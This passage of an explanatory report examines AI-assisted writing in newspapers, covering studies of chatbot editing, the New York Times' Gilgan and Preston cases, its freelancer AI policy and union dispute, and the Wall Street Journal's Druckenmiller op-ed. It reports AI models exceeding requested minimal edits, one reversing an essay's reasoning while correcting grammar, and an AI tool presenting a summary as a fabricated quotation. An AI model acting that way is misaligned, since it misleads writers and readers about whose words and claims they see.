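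No experiment has tested Livingstone's claim directly, since that would mean measuring discoveries that writers failed to make. The closest is *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), which logged the keystrokes of 176 people doing three short pieces of professional writing. People made significantly fewer edits when AI suggested sentences, and they took about as long. Revising less gives writers fewer chances to change their minds. But the tasks were a business proposal and a cover letter, and few people expect to discover anything about themselves by writing those.

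### Advice and rewriting in experiments

Both objections are much stronger if the chatbots rewrote sentences as well as commenting on them. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of help in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (LLMs are large language models). They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to write without AI and giving the other 55 a chatbot to use as they liked.

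Of the 55, 27 had the chatbot generate much of the essay, and the other 28 mostly used it to look things up or get advice. The 27 heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the people without AI did. Estimated from the test statistics, the gaps were about 0.5 and 1.4 standard deviations. The share of essays that took no side on the question was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users. Yet they were about as satisfied with their essays as the people who had written without AI.

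The 28 light users had ratings similar to those of the people without AI. On a map of the essays' meanings, the light users' essays were scattered among the unaided ones, while the heavy users' essays formed a separate, tight cluster.

This is the best available evidence for Gilgan's position, but it has three weaknesses. People chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked only for advice may have been the ones who cared most about their own voice. The group is also small, and a comparison of 28 people with 45 could easily miss a difference of less than half a standard deviation. Finally, some light users did more than ask for advice. The researchers counted people as light users if the chatbot had generated less than 40 percent of the text, and only 12 of the 55 had refused to let it generate any.

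Abdulhai and colleagues then tested the kind of help that Gilgan's remark about rephrasing suggests. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and revised after feedback from a human expert. They gave the original drafts and the feedback to three language models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

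The students made small changes, in directions that varied from student to student, while the models made larger changes that all moved the essays in the same direction. One measure compares how often each word occurs in two versions of a text, on a scale from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no words in common. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the models, averaged 0.48 when asked for a general revision, and GPT-5 mini changed the vocabulary nearly three times as much as the students had.

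Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models removed 31 to 56 percent of the pronouns and increased the adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. In one essay, a student argued that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, kept a qualified version of the conclusion but reversed the reason for it, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

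A contributor would object if a copy editor did this. On this evidence, a chatbot that rewrites edits more heavily and less faithfully than the editor in Gilgan's comparison. The experiment didn't directly compare chatbots with editors, though, because the human revisions came from the essays' own writers. They knew what they had meant, so an outside editor would presumably change more. The essays were also arguments about technology, and a model could less easily drop the pronouns from a story about a mother and her son.

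Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, are more optimistic about meaning and just as worried about style. They had three older models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. The originals varied widely in how complex their writing was, and polishing usually reduced that variation, by 21 to 50 percent where the change was statistically significant. Even when GPT-3.5 corrected only the grammar and syntax of the Reddit stories, the variation shrank by about a quarter. The abstracts became more varied with one combination of model and instruction, but this could have been chance.

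They also found that the rewritten texts kept their meaning, with 87 percent scoring above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity to the original. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Abdulhai and colleagues' findings. A whole text can score very high for similarity even when one changed sentence reverses its argument, and a story has fewer sentences that could do this than an argument does.

A writer who takes advice but composes every sentence herself is like the students who revised their own drafts, or the most cautious light users. These studies suggest that her voice and meaning would change little, though the students got their feedback from a human expert. The results on polishing apply instead to a writer who keeps sentences the chatbot has rephrased, even if she types them in by hand. Gilgan's interview doesn't make clear whether she kept any such sentences.

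### Whether a chatbot's style rubs off

Landymore's objection, that it "seems inevitable" for a chatbot's style to rub off on a constant user, would apply even to a writer who never accepted any of its wording. Gilgan told Dupré that she had reread her earlier pieces to see whether AI had changed her voice, and decided that her style had matured since 2017 but had not been transformed. She attributed the accusations to her being "a technically proficient writer".

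Some evidence suggests that people pick up a chatbot's vocabulary. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that words ChatGPT favors became more common in speech after its release. In an experiment, the researchers also found early signs that people adopt such words after encountering them. But the experiment was a single session, with the test following a short distraction, so it can't show what two years of use would do.

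*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted speech, smaller than the sharp rise in writing. It cautions that many of the words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT, and that showing chatbots cause the change would require following individual speakers for a long time and recording how much AI text each of them saw.

A small experiment did follow individuals, but it measured ideas and solutions to problems, while the objection is about prose. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 students did creative tasks over a week, some with ChatGPT and some without. When the first group lost access on the seventh day, their creativity fell back to its starting level. But their answers remained unusually similar to one another, even in a follow-up 30 days after the experiment, so some of the tool's influence can apparently outlast its use.

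"Inevitable" is too strong for this evidence. The two speech studies concern single words, and the passage that started the accusation has none of the notorious ones. Readers noticed the rhythm of its sentences, and none of these studies measured whether people pick up rhythm from a chatbot. They plausibly do, just as they pick it up from authors they read a lot.

### Whose words they feel like

Gilgan speaks of the essay as her own work, and there is no reason to think she is insincere. Research on psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine", suggests how much importance to give her view.

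Zhang and colleagues measured this feeling with four questions, about ownership, responsibility, and personal and emotional connection to the text. Participants wrote an email without AI and then, in varying order, a proposal with an AI that suggested the next sentence and a cover letter with "Emma", an AI presented as a style and tone coach. Roughly 30 percent of the words in the assisted texts came from AI suggestions that participants accepted. On a seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Calling the AI a coach made little or no difference. Suggestions that imitated the participant's style raised ownership by 0.43 points, even though participants accepted more of them.

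The tasks may explain some of the drop, because the unassisted text was always an email and few people feel attached to a cover letter. But the result for Emma is relevant to the phrase "collaborative editor", because Emma had an editor's job description and still supplied nearly a third of the words.

Other experiments suggest that people's sense of ownership depends on how they use the AI's text. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews earlier work in which people felt more ownership when an AI edited than when it wrote, and more when they worked its suggestions into the text by hand than when software inserted them. In another study, people who had an AI write a whole postcard felt little ownership of the message but didn't regard the AI as its author either. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) cites a direct correlation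 between people's sense of ownership and the share of the text they had written.

Writers also differ in what they want to own. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) describes research in which academic writers most valued their ideas, while creative writers most valued their language. Gilgan's defence is nearly complete by the academic standard, since the events and the decisions were hers. But a personal essay is creative writing, so rephrasing a sentence for the writer takes away more of what she is supposed to contribute.

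A writer's feeling that a text is her own is therefore some evidence that she wrote it, but retyping a suggestion strengthens that feeling without changing where the words came from. A writer who retyped several sentences that AI had rephrased, adjusting them as she went, could honestly believe that AI had generated none of her essay. Gilgan's confidence is consistent with either reading of what she said about editors.

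## How the New York Times responded, March to May 2026

The Times first responded in the week of Tuch's post, with a general statement to Futurism. A spokesperson said journalism at the paper "is inherently a human endeavor" and "that will not change". Dupré reported that the Times also said it was continually assessing best practices for its newsroom, and pointed to its AI policy and ethics handbook. The quoted statement does not address Gilgan's essay or whether it complied with either document.

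Nobody appears to have reported an editors' note or correction on the essay. Dupré wrote about the case again in April and May, after Gilgan had admitted using chatbots, and did not mention a note either time. It is unlikely that the Times added one unnoticed, because reporters were writing about every note it attached to other AI-related pieces that spring.

It is also unclear whether the Times looked into how Gilgan had written the essay. She told Dupré that she didn't know there was a controversy until journalists asked her about it, which suggests that her editors hadn't contacted her about it before then.

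The Times could have published a note repeating what Gilgan told The Atlantic, even without knowing how much of the wording came from a chatbot. It also had reasons to leave the essay alone. Gilgan may not have broken any rule that applied when she wrote it. She was also a private person writing about her family, and many readers would have taken a note above the essay as a finding of misconduct.

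### The Preston review

In late March a reader told the Times that a review by a different freelancer, the author and journalist Alex Preston, resembled one in The Guardian. Preston's review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her* had appeared in the Times on 6 January, and The Guardian had published its review of the book the previous August. According to TheWrap, Preston admitted to the Times that he had used an AI tool to help draft the piece and had failed to catch the material from The Guardian's review.

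The copying is obvious in FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review* (2026), which excerpts The Guardian's own report showing the two texts side by side. Both reviews describe a character as lazy and Machiavellian, in phrases that differ by one comma. The Guardian's review calls the novel "a song of love to a country of contradictions", which became "a love song to a country of contradictions" in the Times.

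On Monday 30 March the Times attached an editors' note to the review. Lee reproduces the note in *A clear violation*. The editors wrote that the tool had put material from the Guardian review into Preston's draft, and that his "reliance on A.I." and his use of another writer's work were a clear violation of the paper's standards. They linked to the Guardian review. Preston had written six reviews for the Times since 2021. He said he hadn't used AI on the earlier ones, and the editors found no problems in them, but the Times stopped working with him.

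Preston's account is similar to Gilgan's. He told TheWrap that he had used an "A.I. editing tool improperly on a draft I had written". The Times described the same conduct as using AI to help draft the review. In his case, the published text shows that the tool did more than edit, because it added another critic's phrases. The quoted statements don't include the tool's name or where it got those phrases. A chatbot that searches the web could have found the Guardian review while looking up the novel.

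If Preston is telling the truth, he asked for an edit, read the result and didn't notice that some of it was new. Even an honest writer, then, may underestimate how much an AI tool changed. Gilgan is less likely to have made the same mistake if she pasted nothing in, because she would have had to type out any sentence that wasn't hers.

### Why Preston's case was easier to act on

The Times could establish what was wrong with Preston's review without an AI detector, because anyone could compare it with the earlier review and Preston confirmed the explanation when the paper asked. Newspapers had rules against copying long before chatbots existed, so the exact AI rules for freelancers in January made little difference.

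The Times had detector results for Gilgan's essay that ranged from no AI to more than 60 percent AI. It also had an admission, but this didn't establish who had composed any particular sentence. No other writer had a complaint against Gilgan.

The penalty available to the Times, dropping a writer, also suited Preston's case better. A regular reviewer who is dropped loses future work, but someone who has placed an essay in "Modern Love" may never have expected to write for the paper again.

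Preston's apology did not make clear exactly what he had done wrong. In *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review* (2026), the literary scholar and critic Bec Kavanagh points out that Preston's statement to The Guardian implies there would have been no problem if he had removed the overlapping language. Kavanagh thinks the use of AI was itself a breach, because readers of a review expect the critic's own response to the book.

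Kavanagh borrows this idea from Philippe Lejeune, a French scholar of autobiography. In Lejeune's "autobiographical pact", the reader accepts what a memoirist says as true, and Kavanagh proposes a similar pact between reviewers and their readers. Lejeune's pact fits a personal essay even better than a review. But it concerns whether the story is true, and nobody has accused Gilgan of inventing events, so her essay would break the pact only if the pact also covered who chose the words.

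The editors' note doesn't make clear whether relying on AI was a violation by itself, because it condemned the AI use and the copying in one sentence. If it was, the Times had to decide whether repeatedly running an essay through chatbots counted as relying on them. Gilgan's admission had been public for five days by then. The Times has not published an answer.

### The Guild's letter

On 7 April, three leaders of the AI subcommittee of the Times Guild, the union for about 1,500 of the paper's employees, wrote to the publisher, the chief executive and senior editors. They cited Preston's review and wrote that readers lose trust when the Times publishes AI-generated work, "intentionally or not". Axios' *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"* (2026) first reported the letter.

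TheWrap's *New York Times Guild Slams Paper's AI Policies as 'Woefully Inadequate'* quotes the Guild's more specific complaints. The Guild said the company told employees to use AI "transparently" but often failed to disclose how it had used AI in stories, and had sometimes credited AI with work that Guild members had done. The Guild also said the company told employees to use AI "ethically" without explaining what that meant. The Guild didn't identify the stories, so outsiders can't check the claims about disclosure. The complaint about vagueness is easier to support, because the 2024 principles don't define "substantial use" and the 2025 staff guidance doesn't set a threshold.

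The Guild also had to negotiate a new contract, as its last one had expired on 28 February. Isaac Aronow, who signed the letter, told Axios that the union's demands included clearer disclosure of AI in the paper's journalism, protections concerning AI in performance reviews, and control over the use of journalists' names, images and likenesses.

Preston's review was evidence that AI could damage the paper, but it was a poor argument for these demands. By the Times's account, Preston told the paper about the AI only after publication. He was a freelancer, so a clearer disclosure rule for staff wouldn't have stopped him, though a clear rule for freelancers might have. The Times sent one out five weeks later.

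Marc Lacey, a managing editor, replied to staff the same day. He agreed that the paper needed strong AI standards but objected to putting restrictions in a multiyear contract while the technology was changing quickly.

### A false quotation by a staff reporter

A week after the letter, the Times made an AI error that did not involve freelancers. Its Canada bureau chief wrote an article about how Prime Minister Mark Carney had built alliances across party lines. According to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the 14 April article falsely quoted Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre as calling politicians who had changed parties "turncoats" in a March speech. The quotation also appeared in print, on page A7.

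Poilievre hadn't said the words the Times attributed to him. A reader questioned the quotation on social media the next day, but the Times didn't correct the article until 1 May, 17 days after publication. It replaced the false quotation with real ones from a speech in April. In the correction, which Dupré reproduced, the Times explained that an AI tool had summarized Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation, and that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

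In its correction, The Times blamed the reporter for not checking, but in its note on Preston's review it also objected to his reliance on AI. The difference is consistent with the staff rules, which allowed journalists to use AI for research and summaries as long as they verified the facts.

By most journalistic standards, this was a more serious error than anything alleged about Gilgan's essay, because the paper attributed invented words to a party leader in a news article. The false quotation seems to have come from research, so a ban on AI drafting wouldn't have prevented the error, but checking the quotation against a recording or transcript of the speech would have.

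### The memo of 12 May

Eleven days after the correction, Susan Wessling, the standards editor, emailed a memo to all the freelancers in the Times's database. It covered AI first, then conflicts of interest, social media and free travel. She wrote that everything freelancers submitted had to be "the product of human creativity and craft". Pugliese published the memo in full.

Wessling told freelancers that they could not submit anything "generated, modified or enhanced" by generative AI tools, or any material that they had put into such a tool. She also told them not to enter any other material intended for their Times work, or any copyrighted text, published or not, into these tools. They could use AI in limited ways, such as "high-level brainstorming" without entering any of this material. With the paper's written approval, they could also use it when reporting on the tools.

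The memo linked to a longer policy, and the passages Dupré quoted from it are stricter than the memo. The policy bars freelancers from using generative AI to help write "any part of a story" or to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing. It names Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity, along with image generators and AI search products such as Google's AI Overviews.

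The rule against entering drafts into a chatbot matters most for a case like Gilgan's, because she has said that she repeatedly showed her draft to one. An editor can apply that rule without knowing which words AI supplied, but would need to know this to apply the ban on AI wording.

The rule about copyrighted text also prohibits a common way of studying a publication. A writer who pasted five old "Modern Love" essays into a chatbot and asked what they had in common would break the rule even before starting her own essay. Wessling gave no reason for the rule, but the Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles, and it had given its own staff a similar instruction about other people's copyrighted material.

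The policy is unclear about some ordinary habits. Search engines may show an AI summary above the results even when the user hasn't requested one, and a freelancer probably couldn't avoid reading it. The policy allows brainstorming with AI but not using AI to "guide" the writing, and a suggestion about which part of a story to tell first could count as either. A word processor's spelling and grammar suggestions may also count as "cleaning up" if generative AI produces them.

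Dupré asked the Times whether such reminders were normal and whether the recent scandals had prompted this one. The paper answered that it often sends freelancers new guidance, and that this time it wanted to make its AI rules clear. That answer leaves open whether the memo was routine or a response to the scandals. Wessling's memo covered several routine subjects, but it put AI first and came after three AI controversies in eight weeks.

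### When the freelancer policy began

The Times has not said when it adopted the policy. Wessling's phrase "periodic reminder" shows only that some version existed before 12 May, and "formalized" may mean that the paper had recently written down an expectation that editors already had.

The Times's statements from March give some support to the view that its written ban on putting drafts into chatbots is recent. When Futurism asked about Gilgan's essay, the Times pointed to its AI policy and its handbook, and the handbook passages Dupré quoted are about human oversight and labeling. Such a ban would have been much more relevant. The editors' note on Preston's review likewise referred only to "The Times's standards", although a rule against using AI to edit would have covered his conduct even without the copying.

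This evidence is weak, because a spokesperson may prefer to cite documents that readers can look up. The Times shared the freelancer policy with contributors as an online document whose text they couldn't copy, so Pugliese had to take screenshots. The ban could have existed for a year without anyone mentioning it to a reporter. But nothing published so far shows that it applied in autumn 2025, so it would be unfair to say that Gilgan broke it.

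### Gilgan's uses under both sets of rules

The table compares what Gilgan described with the two sets of rules. It assumes that the handbook applied to her and that its AI provisions in autumn 2025 were the same ones Dupré quoted in March 2026. Those provisions require human oversight of any AI use, compliance with normal journalistic standards, and labeling when the Times ("we") makes "substantial use" of generative AI.

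| What Gilgan asked for | Under the handbook | Under the freelancer policy |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of online advice about getting into the column | No ban | In doubt: possibly brainstorming, but the policy also names AI search products |
| Whether her draft sounded histrionic or one-sided | No ban | Banned, because the draft went into a chatbot |
| How to show emotion that readers could relate to | No ban | Banned if she entered the draft, otherwise in doubt |
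| How best to construct the piece | No ban, but labeling is in doubt if the advice shaped the whole essay | Banned, because she ran her writing through the chatbots |
| Help to stay on topic or stick to a theme | No ban, but labeling is in doubt | Banned as guiding or editing |
| "Correction" | No ban, but labeling is in doubt | Banned as cleaning up or editing |
| Rephrasing, if she had it | In doubt: labeling may be due, and normal standards might rule out extensive rewriting | Banned as rephrasing |

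Most of the doubts in the handbook column come from the word "substantial". One correction is not substantial, but dozens might be, and the handbook passages that Dupré quoted don't explain how to add them up. It is also unclear who had to oversee the AI. Gilgan read the chatbots' answers and decided what to do with them, which is human oversight of a kind. If the handbook meant oversight by a Times editor, the paper would have needed to know about the chatbots to provide it.

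The freelancer policy removes nearly all of this doubt by treating very different kinds of help alike. A writer breaks the policy whether she asks a chatbot if her draft is unfair to somebody or has it rewrite every paragraph. This is a serious drawback, because asking for criticism seems to do little harm to a writer's own voice, judging by the light users in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues.

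A rule that let writers use chatbots for criticism but not for rewriting would be fairer to writers like Gilgan but harder to apply. Chatbots often offer a new version when asked only for an opinion, and an editor would again have to find out which suggestions the writer had kept.

### Why staff have more freedom

In May, the Times told Dupré, "In-house journalists have separate guidelines for using AI and approved GenAI tools." The February 2025 guidance that Semafor described allowed staff reporters to have an approved tool tighten a paragraph, but freelancers may not ask any generative AI tool to improve one.

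The Times has more control over what its employees do with AI than over what freelancers do. It chooses its employees' tools, sets the terms with suppliers, trains people to use the tools and builds its own software. In *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* (Nguyen, 2025), a member of the paper's staff describes tools for jobs such as sifting through thousands of documents or drafting a dozen search headlines for the same news event. A freelancer using a personal chatbot account is not covered by these arrangements, and may be sending a confidential draft to a company the Times is suing.

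These are good reasons to keep freelancers' drafts out of personal accounts. They don't explain why an approved tool would be safe for a staff reporter but unacceptable for a contributor working on the same kind of article. The paper could give contributors access to its own tools, though that would be a lot of trouble for one essay.

Supervision is probably a better explanation. An editor who works with a reporter every day can ask how a paragraph was written and notice if the reporter's habits change. The column's editors may know a contributor only from a finished essay, a few emails and a phone call. If the Times can't tell whether an outsider has kept to the permitted uses of AI, it is safer not to permit any.

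Pugliese complained that the Times holds freelancers to the same rules as staff while paying them "pocket lint". On AI, the rules for freelancers are even stricter than those for staff. Wessling justified the common standards by saying readers don't distinguish between freelancers and staff journalists. If so, readers who object to AI editing in a "Modern Love" essay have the same reason to object to it in a staff article, where the Times permits some of it.

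### The contract talks

Staff rules could change if the Guild gets the AI provisions it wants in its contract. According to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), the union also demanded a share of licensing revenue and the right of journalists to remove their bylines from work in which the paper had used AI without their knowledge. Aronow said management rejected or altered most of the AI proposals at a bargaining session on 27 April. One of the proposals would have required human oversight of any use of AI.

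The paper's published principles already require that, so the disagreement is largely about who can enforce it. Management can revise its guidelines at any time, but a union can take a breach of contract to arbitration. Axios reported that Politico's union had won such a case the previous year over AI tools that it said violated the publication's editorial standards. A Times spokesperson told CJR that the company favored safeguards but wanted to be able to adapt them.

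Management did offer to guarantee that it would not create digital replicas of journalists' voices, images or likenesses without their consent, and sources told CJR that it had also addressed the use of AI in performance reviews. Neither guarantee covers how AI may be used in an article or what readers should be told about it.

The dispute continued after the freelancer memo. The Guild held a rally in May, and a Times spokesperson accused the union of dragging out the talks, according to Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*. On 17 September union members handed out fliers at the paper's 175th anniversary gala, and Katz (2026) reported in *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala* that AI and health care costs were the main issues. *Picket Sign of the Week* (Phillips, 2026), a Labor Heritage Foundation post, still listed both as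 unresolved on 26 September. Nobody appears to have reported an agreement by early December.

### Enforcing a ban on editing help

Wessling told freelancers in the memo what they couldn't do but described no way of checking. By June the "Modern Love" call for essays had nearly the same wording, so writers could at least learn the rule before submitting. Some will follow it just because it exists. Gilgan spoke openly about using chatbots and seemed to see nothing wrong with it, so a clear instruction might well have stopped her.

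For everyone else, the simplest check is to ask whether they used AI. Daniel Jones already phoned contributors before publication to go over facts and consent, and could have asked then. This might have worked well in 2025, since Gilgan was willing to describe her methods even to reporters investigating her. It will work less well under the ban, because writers who admit using a chatbot could have their essays rejected and so have a reason to hide it.

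A detector could help editors spot AI wording. Pangram's figures for version 3.0 imply that it wrongly flags 0.16 percent of human-written essays. At that rate, running it on the column's 52 accepted essays a year would produce about one false alarm every 12 years, while running it on all 10,000 submissions would produce about 16 a year. So it makes sense to test only the essays the editors want to publish, and to treat a flag as a reason to ask questions. But a detector can't catch writers who only asked a chatbot to critique their draft, which the policy also forbids.

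An editor could learn more by asking for earlier drafts of an essay, or for the editing history that many word processors keep, and checking whether whole paragraphs appeared at once. Someone determined to cheat could retype a chatbot's text slowly, and an honest writer may work on paper or delete old files. Still, asking 52 people a year for drafts is a small task for a column that already checks their facts. Drafts would also give writers who hadn't used AI some evidence to show if a reader later accused them.

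So far the Times has depended heavily on readers to spot problems. One noticed the Guardian's phrases in Preston's review, another questioned Poilievre's quotation, and Tuch flagged Gilgan's essay. The first two could point to evidence anyone could check. Tuch had only the style of the prose, and a stricter policy doesn't make style better evidence.

The ban makes it easier for the Times to act when a writer admits to using AI. If Gilgan submitted the same essay today and gave the same interview, the paper wouldn't have to work out whether a chatbot had been her editor or her ghostwriter, because putting the draft into one would be enough to break the ban. The policy is much less useful when a writer denies using AI. That happened with the opinion essay of 25 November 2026, six months after the memo, when the paper again had a detector's score that conflicted with a contributor's word.

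## August 2026: The Wall Street Journal defends an AI-written op-ed

The opinion editor of The Wall Street Journal defended Stanley Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor who had written an op-ed for the paper and said he wrote everything with AI. Three months earlier, the Times had told its freelancers not to use chatbots on their drafts.

On Monday 24 August, the Journal published "Let the Bond Market Speak", in which Druckenmiller criticized Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening in the bond market to hold down long-term interest rates. The two had worked together under George Soros, so the op-ed would have attracted attention however it was written. Readers soon picked out phrases such as "that isn't a crisis. It is an invoice", a negative parallelism like the ones in Gilgan's essay, and posted results from Pangram. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, posted one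 that classified the text as 100 percent AI.

NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI* quotes Druckenmiller telling the Washington news outlet the next day, "of course I used AI". He said he wasn't embarrassed and compared it to using a calculator for math. But he denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. His account is compatible with Pangram's score, since Pangram's strongest label also covers heavily rewritten human drafts. It leaves little doubt that some of the wording was AI's, but it doesn't show how much.

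*Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reported that the Journal had not told readers about the use of AI and added no disclosure after Druckenmiller confirmed it. A company spokeswoman said the newsroom had different standards from the editorial page. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reported that some newsroom staff and the paper's union were worried about the precedent.

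### Gigot's case for printing it

Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion pages, defended the op-ed in a statement that Tuesday and in a column later in the week. He said the Journal asks whether a contribution reflects "an author's original argument" and whether the author has "the standing and credibility to make it". Druckenmiller had written for the Journal before, and Gigot said nobody could doubt that the op-ed expressed Druckenmiller's genuine opinion.

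Roush (2026) reprinted much of Gigot's column in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*. Gigot wrote that his own staff may not use AI to draft anything, because readers need to know that the Journal's writers aren't "subcontracting our ideas or prose" to a machine. He considered outside contributors different because most readers want their expertise. They aren't professional writers, he wrote, and many politicians and chief executives already employ speechwriters or hire a firm to write for them.

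The argument is stronger than the phrase "AI-written op-ed" suggests. Investors wanted to know whether Bessent's former mentor thought the policy would fail, and they learned that from the op-ed. If the Journal printed only experts who write well, its readers would miss the views of many who don't. Readers also know from the byline whom to hold responsible. Druckenmiller accepted that responsibility when he told NOTUS, "My name is on the piece. It's my message."

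Gigot also doubted that a disclosure rule could work. As the Greek newspaper To Vima paraphrased his column, he asked whether editors would have to interrogate every contributor about exactly how they had used a chatbot. He cited Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist who has said she uses AI as a sounding board, and suspected that many others did the same. He thought critics faulted Druckenmiller mainly for admitting that he had used AI.

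But the difficulty of questioning everyone can't explain the missing disclosure on this op-ed. By Tuesday Gigot knew that Druckenmiller had used AI, and one sentence above the article would have told readers. Gigot could have added it and still defended publication just as firmly. His comments about his own staff support adding it. If readers need to know that the Journal's columnists write their own prose, they presumably also care when a contributor hasn't.

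Gigot's test also assumes that authors know which arguments are theirs. Requarth (2026) challenges this in *Feels like thinking*, arguing that people who use AI will insist the ideas are their own when science suggests they may not be able to tell. The test is fairly easy to apply to Druckenmiller, because he has held public views on markets for decades and an editor could compare the op-ed with them. It would be much harder to apply to a first-time contributor with no public record.

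The weakest part of the defense was the calculator comparison, which came from Druckenmiller rather than Gigot. Susie Banikarim pointed out in Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop* that a calculator can do a sum but can't build a financial model or choose its assumptions. A language model asked to write an argument makes many such choices, including which reason comes first and how strongly to state it. The author can overrule these choices, as Druckenmiller says he often did, but only after noticing them.

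### What other newspapers allow

The other large papers whose rules are known are stricter. According to Albergotti, the Times bars AI from "developing and drafting guest essays". Spiers, in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed*, says her contract as a contributing writer for the paper's Opinion section forbids AI in any aspect of writing her columns. She doesn't say when that clause was added, so we can't tell from it which rule applied to Gilgan.

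The Washington Post requires guest writers to confirm that their work was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". The literal wording would rule out even an ordinary spelling checker, so contributors may treat the declaration as a formality. The paper had earlier planned to expand opinion writing with the help of an AI writing coach called Ember. Katz (2025), in *Will The Washington Post Embrace the AI Slush Pile?*, criticized the plan because she feared it would produce generic work.

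The Post's declaration is relevant to Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, who wrote the guest column about AI cheating at universities that Pangram rated 100 percent AI. He said ChatGPT had refined a few arguments and checked the grammar. He also told Semafor there was evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him.

Early detectors did show such a bias, though newer tests of Pangram haven't found one. In any case, Schnell agrees that he used ChatGPT, so he and Pangram disagree only about how much. His reply raises a more awkward question about the declaration, which seems to exclude having ChatGPT refine an argument. The Post would not comment on the flagged articles, and it isn't known whether Schnell made the declaration or how he understood it.

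The Times also did not comment on the one guest essay in its pages that was labeled as AI in Semafor's count, by Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency. Easterly did not respond to Semafor either, so the only evidence that she used AI is a detector's label.

The Financial Times had to apply its rule two weeks before Druckenmiller's op-ed. Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard professor, had written a column for the paper about American tariffs, based on research he had been doing for more than 20 years. After readers complained about the style, the paper added a note at the top saying that AI had condensed a longer draft before submission, and that the paper's code "specifically prohibits the use of AI in the writing process".

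In *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI*, Drezner (2026) considers this a clear breach of the paper's rules but is less sure how serious it was. He quotes Ren LaForme of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, who asked how condensing a column differs from using AI to cut 200 words from a draft. In *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, Tofel (2026) doubts that it makes sense to forbid people to condense their own work with AI, given that Microsoft Word has long flagged problems in their sentences.

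The answer depends on whether the chatbot only deleted sentences, leaving the author's own words, or wrote new ones. A chatbot asked to shorten a column will often write new, shorter sentences, and readers complained that Hausmann's sentences sounded like AI. Experiments by Abdulhai and colleagues showed that even a request for minimal edits can produce substantial changes. A newspaper could reasonably allow AI to suggest cuts but not to rephrase what remains, but an editor who receives only the short version can't tell whether the AI rephrased anything.

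After Gigot's defense, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers whether they would do the same. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that none of those who answered said yes. The article gives answers from six named papers, including the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, which no longer has an opinion section, but doesn't give the total number of replies. The unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because an editor who was quietly accepting AI-written op-eds would have had little reason to reply.

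The Media Copilot, which published the article, lists a generative AI program as an author and discloses at the end that AI drafted the text and human editors revised it.

The table sets out the known rules and applies each to a common request, asking a chatbot to tighten a draft.

| Newspaper | Rule for outside opinion writers | Could a chatbot tighten the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | The argument must be the author's own, and the author must have standing to make it | Yes |
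| The New York Times | No AI in developing or drafting guest essays | No |
| The Washington Post | Writers must confirm that they did not create or manipulate the piece with AI | No |
| Financial Times | No AI in the writing process | No |
| Los Angeles Times | AI for research and reporting, but no generated text | Probably not, since it would generate the new sentences |
| USA Today | No AI beyond basic spelling and grammar checks | No |
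| Chicago Tribune | Opinions "crafted and honed by humans" | No |

These papers have no dependable way to enforce their rules. Megan Schrader of The Denver Post told Benton that her paper runs submissions through a detector made by Grammarly, yet she has no doubt that some AI-written pieces have slipped into print. Helen Jung of The Oregonian had tried detectors and didn't find them especially reliable. A two-person team in Pittsburgh had relied on "gut". The news site New York Focus ran 43 recent op-eds by New York politicians through Pangram, which flagged most of them as containing at least some AI text.

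Chris Jones, the Chicago Tribune's editorial page editor, gave Benton the bluntest answer, ending with "Period." He had also faced an accusation like Tuch's. *Did the Tribune publish an AI written op-ed?*, by Zorn, lists negative parallelisms from a Tribune op-ed about parking and city streets, including "This is not chaos; it is the heartbeat of a functioning community". Zorn thought these might only be a habit of the writer, who did not reply to him. The Tribune's rule, however firm, could not establish who had written those sentences. Jones's response to the accusation included harsh criticism of the accuser.

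### Op-eds and ghostwriters

Gigot asked how a politician's use of a speechwriter differs from "using AI to streamline an essay". Many people who disliked Druckenmiller's op-ed found the question hard to answer, because newspapers have printed ghostwritten op-eds for decades without telling readers.

Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) argued that using AI for op-eds is "just replacing one form of slop with another", because junior staff and public relations firms have long written them for prominent people, often making them as bland as possible. Semafor still thought the Journal should disclose any substantive use of AI.

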